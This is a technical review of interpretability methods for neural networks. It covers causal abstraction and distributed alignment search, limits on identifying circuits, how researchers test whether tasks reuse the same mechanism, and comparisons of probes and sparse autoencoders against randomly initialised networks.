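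Both problems matter for reuse. In network B, each operation has its own copy of z. Suppose a researcher claims that both operations read h1 and that h2 is irrelevant. Scrubbing scrambles h2 and half of the comparisons go wrong, so the claim fails, as it should. If she instead claims that both operations read one variable, z, stored in h1 and h2 together, scrubbing replaces the pair with the pair from another input that has the same z. The two pairs are identical, so nothing changes and the claim passes.

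### Any algorithm can match if the map is free

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS, takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesised algorithm. That reading depends on DAS using only rotations. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and some networks do store information non-linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly under these five assumptions:

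1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different hidden states.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that would produce it.
4. The network has room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can do the algorithm's computation itself. Each hidden state belongs to only one input, so the map can give the value of any variable for that input, as a lookup table would. A swap then creates a combination of values that may not belong to any input. The third assumption guarantees that some hidden state gives the answer the algorithm requires, and the map can be defined to pair the combination with that state, so the match is perfect whatever the network is doing.

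The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the task of finding the indirect object, as in the sentence about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a reversible neural network as the map, they reached an IIA of 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover this result. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five other random initialisations of the largest model, the search for a map failed on one of them.

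Training reduced how complex the map had to be to match the model. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only as training progressed. The linear map's match roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

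This pattern suggests that training puts the relevant information into a simpler form. Sutter and colleagues know of no formal argument for preferring the linear map, though they find it tempting to conclude that the trained model represents the variable linearly. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself. The non-linear representation dilemma is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables the network really uses, while those who allow any map can match almost anything. The same trade-off arose with probes, where Hewitt and Liang worried that a powerful probe could learn the task itself.

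### What generalisation adds

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had used similar arguments to show that claims about what a physical system computes become trivial if the rules for mapping are loose enough. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem and treat it as a stronger version of those arguments. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. They hold that even a contrived map can establish implementation, since an experimenter can use it to work out how to control the network, but they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour.

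They give an example based on the puzzle with four objects. Let e1 be 1 if the first pair is equal and e2 be 1 if the second pair is. Suppose a circuit computes e1 and, in a single separate step, the final answer a, without ever storing e2. Because e2 is 1 exactly when e1 and a are equal, we can rename the circuit's states as values of e1 and e2, and the circuit then seems to compute both equalities before comparing them. To change e1 while keeping e2 fixed under this renaming, an experimenter has to flip both e1 and a. She is then setting the answer herself, so its agreement with the algorithm is weak evidence of how the circuit normally finds it. This renaming is not linear, so a rule allowing only linear maps would exclude it.

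Geiger, Harding and Icard think the best constraint depends on the purpose of the explanation. Researchers usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs, after further training, or on a task whose limits nobody has fully specified, as well as account for answers they have already seen. An algorithm helps with this if the same variables also describe how the network handles new inputs, which is unlikely when the map has little to do with how the network works. Linear maps are a reasonable first choice because later parts of a network can easily use linearly encoded information, but other networks and tasks may call for other maps.

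An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this emphasis on generalisation. Their main tests used new sentences containing names from the map's training data. When they tested the map on new names instead, they could no longer align the random 410-million-parameter model, even with a complex map. The trained model still gave a perfect match with a non-linear map and a fairly good one with a linear map. A map that works for new names must rely on something the network does similarly for all names. This is much better evidence than the original 100 per cent match, though it concerns one task and one model.

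Geiger, Harding and Icard also remark that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty learning the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees, but they had this difficulty with only one of the algorithms, the one that stores the first object in the puzzle. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent with 1.28 million training examples. When the map was trained on only 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99 per cent on those examples, presumably by memorising them. The maps for other algorithms were learnable, so researchers cannot rely on contrived alignments being hard to find.

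Another option is to make assumptions about the network instead of the map. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that a method can recover an abstraction without a hypothesised algorithm if the network's connections have a low-rank structure, in which many small parts play similar roles. Any conclusion reached this way depends on the network having that structure.

### How many explanations fit a tiny network?

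Many explanations can satisfy even a strict criterion. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when two bits differ and 0 otherwise. The network was small enough for them to list the possible explanations, which they did in two ways.

They first looked for circuits by running each possible subset of neurons and connections as its own network. They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning ones that made no errors. For each one, they then listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 535.8 labellings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

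They also started from algorithms, testing two of the 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and negation at the depth they considered. For each algorithm, they searched for groups of neurons that matched its variables with an IIA of 100 per cent. They found 159 such mappings that were minimal by their definition, with at least one for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was identifiable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the alignment between a given network and a given algorithm is not unique.

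As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Under 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

The number fell when one network had to compute several logic gates at once, but it did not change significantly beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected the fall because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. The finding is encouraging for research on reuse, which always involves several tasks, but the researchers did not test whether the gates shared any neurons.

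These counts should not be taken as estimates for language models. Two bits have only four combinations, so an explanation of XOR only has to match four cases, while a language model's behaviour on varied text could rule out far more explanations. The counts also treat the same algorithm in a different place as a different explanation, even if the two places largely overlap. On the other hand, some of the searches were incomplete and missed valid explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. The experiment shows that a perfect score does not imply a unique explanation, but it does not show how many explanations would score perfectly in a large model.

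### Is sharing relative to the level of description?

Networks A and B show how this applies to reuse. One algorithm stores z in a single variable used for both reporting and comparing. Another stores z in two variables, one for each operation. The table gives the IIA for each operation, in per cent, when the base and source have independent random values of z.

| Algorithm | What we swap | Network A: report, compare | Network B: report, compare |
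|---|---|---|---|
| One shared variable | h1 and h2 together | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| One shared variable | h1 alone | 100, 100 | 100, 50 |
| Two separate variables | h1 or h2, one at a time | 100, 50 | 100, 100 |

If we swap h1 and h2 together, the shared algorithm fits B perfectly, but swapping them separately reveals two variables. A swap that has the wrong effect still scores 50 per cent, because half of the pairs have the same z and agree anyway.

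None of the safeguards discussed so far would catch the mistake. DAS can fit the shared algorithm to B with one direction, (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, because swapping along it changes both copies at once. This map is linear, simple and correct for every future input. The fit is perfect because B behaves like the shared algorithm whenever its two copies agree. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented.

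Geiger and colleagues found a similar case in a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether the first word implies the second matched part of the ninth layer with an IIA of 100 per cent. The researchers then searched inside that part with a second rotation and split it almost perfectly, with an IIA of 97 to 98 per cent, into one piece for each word's identity. BERT had therefore stored the two words there, for later layers to compare, rather than the relation between them. In the puzzle with four objects, the same search failed to find the first object inside the variable for equality, which supports the view that those networks had computed the relation itself.

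Searching inside the shared direction would find nothing in B, because a single direction has no smaller parts. The researcher has to search the whole hidden state for a swap that changes reports without changing comparisons. Swapping h1 does this in B. No swap can do it in A, even with an unrestricted map, because both operations use the same number, and no value of h1 makes A report 1 while comparing as if z were 0. The network computes this state before it receives the request, so the map cannot depend on which operation will follow, and the theorem of Sutter and colleagues therefore does not apply.

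So the description "one shared variable" is correct for both networks at a coarse level, but separate swaps reveal a real difference between them. These swaps put B into states where its copies disagree, which never happens in an ordinary run, so they carry the usual risk of activating dormant pathways. An intervention can also be too fine. Path patching can change h1 in the comparing operation's input alone, which would make even network A look local. Any two consumers have separate connections to what they read, so a claim of reuse has to be about the state at a named layer, and the swaps that test it have to divide that state but not the connections leading out of it.

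## How can one tell that several tasks use the same mechanism?

Few studies of reuse start from one state and look for the consumers that read it. Most find a circuit for each of several tasks and compare the circuits. Researchers use the word "reuse" for four different results:

- Recurrence: the same components matter on many examples of one task.
- Overlap: the circuits for two tasks have components in common.
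- Shared damage: ablating a component makes the network worse at both tasks.
- Shared content: both tasks read the same information from the same state.

Only shared content is causal reuse in the full sense. Recurrence concerns a single task, and two tasks can both fail without the same component even though each reads different information from it. Network D, another constructed example, stores two independent bits, z and y, in one number, h1 = z + 2y. One of its operations reports z and the other reports y. Both circuits contain h1 and both operations fail without it, but the operations use no information in common.

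### Comparing networks A, B and D

Suppose a researcher replaces part of the hidden state with the same part from another, randomly chosen run. An operation that depends on that part then gives the right answer only half the time. The table gives the resulting fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Part replaced | Network A: report z, compare | Network B: report z, compare | Network D: report z, report y |
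|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| h1 alone | 50, 50 | 50, 0 | 50, 50 |
| h2 alone | 0, 0 | 0, 50 | 0, 0 |

Replacing the whole state makes the three networks look the same. Replacing h1 alone distinguishes A from B but not from D. To distinguish A from D, the researcher has to copy h1 from a run with a different z but the same y. This changes both of A's operations but only one of D's.

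Overlap depends on the unit in the same way. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If the unit is the whole hidden state, the index is 1 for all three networks. If the unit is a single number, the index is 1 for A and D but 0 for B.

Two circuits that share most of their components may not reproduce a model's behaviour equally well. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared two automatic methods for finding circuits in GPT-2 small. Both produced circuits that shared most of their components with circuits from earlier studies, but one method's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully.

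### Repairing one task with knowledge of another

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) presents early and influential evidence for reuse that goes well beyond overlap. It studies two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the indirect-object task, the model has to pick "Mary" over "John". In the Colored Objects task, it reads a description of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of one of them. The model always named one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6 per cent of the time.

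Path patching suggested that the model uses similar steps for the indirect-object and Colored Objects tasks. Some heads detect a repeated word, others use the repetition to direct attention, and mover heads copy whatever they attend to. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78 per cent) were in both, four were only in the indirect-object circuit, and three were only in the Colored Objects circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads. Merullo and colleagues also note that in GPT-2 small, the circuit for comparing years shares essentially no heads with the indirect-object circuit.

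The two circuits differ mainly in how they direct the mover heads. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, other heads steer them towards the object in question, while the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours and give no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that a proper inhibition signal should help in Colored Objects too. They took three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and forced all four to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes.

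The accuracy alone is limited evidence, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The head that lowers scores would be expected to help once it attends to those colours, and adjusting it alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent. Adjusting only the inhibition heads is more informative, because the mover heads then changed as expected from the indirect-object circuit. They attended less to the wrong colours and their contribution to the answer roughly tripled, while accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent.

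This is good evidence that the mover heads respond to the same kind of signal in both tasks. The inhibition heads, however, made the model slightly worse in ordinary runs of Colored Objects, so the repair shows that they can influence the answer, but not that the model normally relies on them for this task. The researchers also set the attention by hand instead of copying a signal from one task into the other, so the experiment does not directly test for shared content.

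### Separate parts for separate subtasks

If tasks share mechanisms, a network might have a distinct part for each subtask and combine the parts as needed. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for such parts in networks trained to find the odd one out among four images. In one version, three images show a shape that is inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth breaks one of these conditions. A network could check the two conditions separately or match each image against a template for the whole arrangement.

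The researchers froze the trained network and trained a mask that keeps only some of its weights, so that the remaining subnetwork could classify images as inside or outside. They then tested the subnetwork on images that required checking for contact instead. They also deleted the subnetwork from the full network and ran both tests again. If the network performs the two checks separately, the subnetwork should do better on inside than on contact, and the network without it should do better on contact than on inside.

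Many of the image networks showed this pattern, as did small language models trained on grammatical agreement, but the results were mixed. In networks that had to check both whether shapes were in contact and how many there were, checking contact seemed to rely on a small subnetwork of its own, while checking number was more spread out. Three of the patterns, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those in randomly initialised networks.

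Testing both subtasks after each change is a strength of this design, because damage to one subtask is little evidence of separation if the other suffers equally. But the experiment tests whether two subtasks are separate within one task. Showing reuse would require evidence that the subnetwork for contact also serves another task in the same network, and Lepori and colleagues trained a new network for each combination of checks. They note that Csordás and colleagues had looked for reuse more directly and found that subnetworks for one portion of a dataset often failed on other portions.

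### Consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of circuits across tasks. It tested whether a task's circuit is consistent, meaning that the same components recur across examples, and whether it is specific, meaning that the task depends on its own circuit more than on other tasks' circuits. The six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. The five models had two to four billion parameters and came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

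For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every component mattered and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit, C_i. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, of which a model has between 234 and 1,188, and once with individual MLP neurons, of which it has between 229,376 and 350,208. The task's circuit, S, consists of the components that appear in at least half of the example circuits. Consistency is then

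reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|.

If three examples have the circuits {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b}, the task's circuit is {a, b}, and reuse is the average of 1, 1/2 and 1, or 83 per cent.

A consistent circuit might still be unimportant, so Li and Subramani also set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing a large part of any network does damage. They therefore compared the result with a capacity-matched control, a random set of components from outside the circuit with the same number of each type:

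necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy.

Finally, they removed the circuits of the other tasks. For a task T,

specificity gap = fall in accuracy on T without T's circuit − average fall in accuracy on T without another task's circuit.

A gap of zero means that removing another task's circuit does as much harm to T as removing its own.

Li and Subramani ran all their experiments with two methods for estimating importance, both of which approximate patching with gradients. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), introduced by Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean input, so that a component isn't missed because the gradient is zero at one point. Relevance patching (RelP) changes the rules for computing the gradient.

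| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse (%) | 88.6 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent but barely specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but inconsistent. The 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. It is close to zero in the other three models. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave similar results.

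High consistency is weak evidence of a mechanism for the task. Li and Subramani followed a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, through its training. The components recurred most in the first 32 billion tokens, when accuracy on addition, ARC and the colour questions was still near chance. Consistency can come from the format of the questions. In one Gemma model, they used a sparse autoencoder's latents as components and removed the 256 latents that recurred across indirect-object sentences. The model still answered every question correctly. When they instead removed each sentence's own most important latents, the right name became far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the name vary from sentence to sentence.

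The two methods also disagree about which components matter. Their scores for the same example have an average rank correlation of 0.36. The circuits of heads and blocks that they find for the same task have a Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas the circuits that EAP-IG finds for two different tasks average 0.56. By this measure, changing the method alters a circuit more than changing the task does. A researcher who finds that two tasks' circuits overlap therefore needs to check the overlap with another method before attributing it to the network.

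### Coarse units or general-purpose machinery?

Li and Subramani looked for task-specific parts of circuits. They divided each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components unique to each task, counting only components that appeared in every example's circuit, and removed each set separately. Removing the shared core did the most harm on every task except addition. Removing the components unique to one task generally hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, losing 95 per cent of its accuracy when its unique components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25 per cent.

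One explanation is that heads and blocks are too large to isolate a mechanism. The circuit sizes support this: the addition circuit contains about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. In the Gemma models, the indirect-object task and logical expressions have identical circuits, so the specificity gap between those two tasks must be zero. Removing nearly every MLP block will break almost any ability, whatever the blocks compute for each task. Circuits this large also leave too few blocks outside them for an exact capacity-matched control, which makes their necessity scores hard to trust. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem, because it compares circuits with each other.

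A network can also represent more features than it has neurons or dimensions, which is called superposition. Two tasks can then share an MLP block while relying on different features in it, much as the two operations in network D share h1.

The other explanation is that the shared components really are general-purpose. A model might learn a few operations, such as looking up a fact or copying a word from the text, and apply them to many tasks. The overlap would then reflect how the model works rather than a flaw in the method. Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that all six circuits share in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen are MLP blocks, whose roles they did not study, and three are attention heads. One head mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that do little. Another attends strongly to the tokens each task is about, with 34 per cent of its attention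 on the digits in addition problems and 47 per cent on the names in indirect-object sentences.

Both explanations are probably right about different components. Different neurons within the shared MLP blocks matter for different tasks, which suggests that much of the overlap in blocks arises because each block contains so many neurons. The head that attends to digits and names looks like a general-purpose component, but it passes on digits in one task and names in the other, so a component can serve both tasks without giving them the same content. Ablation can't distinguish the two explanations, because it removes everything a component does at once.

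Smaller units do not necessarily solve the problem either. If several neurons jointly encode one shared direction, as in the rotated version of network A, no single neuron is the right unit. In the Gemma model, sparse autoencoder latents behaved much like neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of normal accuracy for latents and 29.7 per cent for neurons, and mean reuse was 17.3 per cent for latents and 9.4 per cent for neurons. Li and Subramani tested latents in only one model, and none of their models had more than four billion parameters.

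### Sharing within and between domains

Larger models also show task-specific sets of neurons, though related tasks share more of them. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning, which draw on different networks in the human brain. For each task, they selected the 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons with the highest estimated importance.

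The sets of neurons selected for two tasks had an average Jaccard index of 12.9 per cent when the tasks came from the same domain and 3.0 per cent when they came from different domains. Both figures are far above the 0.05 per cent expected for random sets of the same size, so the domains are only partly separate. Some overlap above chance is expected, however, because the selected neurons are concentrated in the same layers.

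Han and colleagues then tested whether one task's neurons matter for another. They ran the second task but replaced the values of the first task's neurons with those from a version of the question that has a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent when the two tasks were from the same domain and 2.5 per cent when they were from different domains. They left out tests of a task on its own neurons, which would have inflated the same-domain figure.

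| Domain of the neurons | Fall on other tasks in the domain (%) | Fall on tasks in other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Tasks in a domain also tend to have similar vocabulary, which could produce the same pattern without any shared reasoning. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. Controlling for similarity between the prompts also left some of the overlap unexplained. Vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

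The first row doesn't rule out that reasoning tasks use the model's language abilities. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, so they could have missed neurons that help to parse the question earlier in the prompt and serve every domain. Shared damage within a domain is good evidence that related tasks depend on common neurons, but it doesn't establish that the tasks use the same information from those neurons. Brain research has the same problem. According to *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), activity in the same brain regions has long been compatible with both shared and distinct computations.

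### A test for shared content

Networks A, B and D suggest what a better test needs. B shows that the researcher has to alter a small part of the state, not the whole layer. D shows that she has to change one piece of information at a time and check that each answer changes to the one the new information implies, not just that accuracy falls.

Suppose she patches a state s from runs that differ from the originals only in z. For each consumer i, let F_i be the share of runs in which the answer becomes the one that the new z implies. Let C_i be the same share after a control patch, which makes a change of equal size to another part of the same layer. Then

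shared effect = the smallest value of F_i − C_i among the consumers.

In network A, patching h1 gives F = 100 per cent for both reporting and comparing, and patching an unused number gives C = 0, so the shared effect is 100 per cent. In network B, F is 100 per cent for reporting but 0 for comparing, so the shared effect is 0.

As a further control, patching s from a run with the same z should change nothing. Tasks that don't depend on z should also keep their answers, since a patch that disrupts the whole network will affect every consumer. In network D, reporting y doesn't depend on z, so it stays correct when only z changes, although ablating h1 would have made it wrong.

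Even a high shared effect does not show whether a smaller patch would change one consumer without the other, as it does in B, or whether the network relies on s in ordinary runs.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) comes close to this design in a study of language models. In "I know who the man liked", "who" stands for the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. In "I know that the man liked", an object such as "him" still has to follow. Linguists call the first pattern a filler–gap dependency. It occurs in many constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked".

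One study used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in the residual stream of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Patching along this direction from a sentence with a gap into one without should make the model expect the sentence to end. The study used seven constructions, training the direction on some and testing it on others. It also included two control tasks that patching should not affect. The first was subject-verb agreement. The second required the same choice between a full stop and "him", but the choice depended on whether the verb takes an object, as "liked" does and "ran" does not. The second control is especially useful because a direction that only made full stops more likely would affect it too.

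In single-clause sentences, the patch had a significantly larger effect on the held-out constructions than on either control, at every position tested. The researchers found similar results in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes the work as evidence for a shared representation to which the constructions contribute unequally. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) has since applied the same kind of search to other languages, including German, Dutch and French.

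The sharing is far from complete. Directions trained on common constructions tended to work well on rarer ones, but directions trained on rarer constructions worked less well on common ones. If two constructions used the same direction, a search on either should find it, and transfer should be about equally strong both ways. Transfer was also weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing. Directions trained on single-clause sentences worked at the start of longer sentences, lost much of their effect around the first verb and partly recovered by the last verb. Boguraev and colleagues also took the largest effect across layers for each comparison, so two constructions could score well because of states in different layers.

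The experiment varies the sentence that produces the state, but it always tests the state's effect on the model's prediction of the next word. It is therefore stronger evidence that different constructions produce a state in a common format than that several processes use that state. To test the second claim, a researcher could patch the same direction and check whether this also changes the model's answer to a later question, such as whom the man liked.

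## What happens when the same tools are run on random networks?

Researchers use a control patch to compare the effect of changing one state with the effect of changing another part of the same layer. They can extend this idea to whole networks by repeating the analysis on a null model, which is a network or dataset built to lack the claimed structure.

The usual null model for testing whether training produced a mechanism is a network with the same architecture but random weights. Suppose a probe reads a property from a trained network with 80 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. If similar probes reach 77 per cent on random networks, training could explain only 3 of the 30 points above chance. This comparison gave much stronger results for Othello-GPT, because probes for the board made far more errors on a copy with random weights than on the trained network.

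### The dead salmon

This comparison has a famous precedent in brain imaging. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to track the task.

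A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes, each of which is tested separately. If one test in a thousand gives a false positive, about 130 volumes will pass by chance. Bennett and colleagues argued that researchers should correct for the number of tests, most simply by dividing the significance threshold by that number. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, the study changed how the field thinks about these corrections.

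*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake in a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged the hidden states over each sentence. They then tested many directions in each layer for a correlation with positive or negative sentiment, deliberately without correcting for the number of tests. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of 0.05, though the researchers expect correction to remove them. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than guessing. The researchers are more worried about results that beat guessing by enough to survive correction but are no stronger than those from a random network.

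### Testing a score against random networks

To catch such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on B null networks and computing

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the trained network. If that network were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest possible p-value, about 0.048 for B = 20 and 0.0099 for B = 100. With 20 null networks, if even one matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the 0.05 threshold.

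Testing several layers calls for more null networks. BERT has 12 layers, so dividing a threshold of 0.05 by 12 gives about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null networks to reach. An alternative that needs fewer is to compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each null network. Choosing the best layer then gives the trained network no unfair advantage, since the null networks get the same choice.

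The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location, and a probe after the last random layer still explained about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, which is strong evidence that training improved the representation of location, but the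 improvement was small. A small gain can amount to many standard deviations when the random networks' scores barely vary.

### Why random networks score so well

Random networks can hold real information about their inputs. Suppose each word w has a random embedding e_w, and the hidden state is the average embedding over a review of n words, in which w occurs c_w times:

h = (1/n) · Σ c_w · e_w.

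A linear probe with weights v then computes

v·h = (1/n) · Σ c_w · (v·e_w),

which amounts to giving each word a score, v·e_w, and averaging the scores. Training the probe can make the score high for "superb" and low for "dull". The probe then detects sentiment from the choice of words, although the network has learned nothing. Random layers on top preserve much of this information, because each layer adds to the residual stream without clearing it first.

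A positive finding can therefore be true even when the null score is high. BERT's hidden states do carry information about sentiment, and beating guessing is enough to show this. The random network is the right baseline for the stronger claim that training created the information or made it easier to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech, where what matters is how much the trained network adds to what the tokens already contain.

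A network that fails to beat the null may still use the information. If network A received z directly in its input, a random network might preserve z just as well as A does. Both of A's operations would still depend on h1, but comparing probe scores could not reveal this.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model explain each one based on text that activated it. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in further examples activated the latent.

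The experiment covered the trained models and three random versions of them: one with the weights from before training, one with weights redrawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one with redrawn weights but the trained embeddings. A further control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores on meaningful input, while the control, which had trained weights but meaningless input, scored near chance. A high score therefore seems to depend more on consistent input than on anything the network has learned. The random versions did relatively worse in small models. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

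The latents themselves were different. In the random versions, many responded to a single token, such as "trainers" or "papers", which is easy to explain. To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed

H = −Σ q_t · log q_t,

where q_t is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token t. H is 0 if the latent responds to only one token. It rose through the layers of the trained models and tended to be lower in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

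Autoencoders work on random networks partly because a random matrix preserves sparse structure. If an input is x = D·s, where most entries of s are zero, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives W·x = (W·D)·s, which is still a sum of a few directions, though different ones. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their inputs sparser, but they do not know which effect matters more in transformers. They stress that autoencoders may still find learned features in trained models, but that a high average score is not enough to show that they do.

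### Newer baselines for autoencoders

Trained and random networks differ more sharply in whether a latent reappears when the autoencoder is trained again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, varying only their random starting weights. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. On a random GPT-2, the stable group was much smaller and unstable latents dominated, although automatic explanations could still score well.

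This makes stability a useful check on claims of reuse. If two tasks seem to share a latent that doesn't appear in another autoencoder, the overlap may be an accident of training. But unstable latents aren't necessarily noise. Those from different autoencoders spanned much the same subspace, so the autoencoders may have been dividing one real region in different ways.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. These partly randomised autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for isolating concepts such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

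The match is less striking than it sounds, because the most successful version could still learn a good deal. Each direction could move away from its random starting point as long as the cosine similarity between the two stayed at or above 0.8, which leaves room for a new component 0.6 times as long as the direction itself. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. But frozen directions could still match full training at isolating concepts, with a score of 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict on autoencoders.

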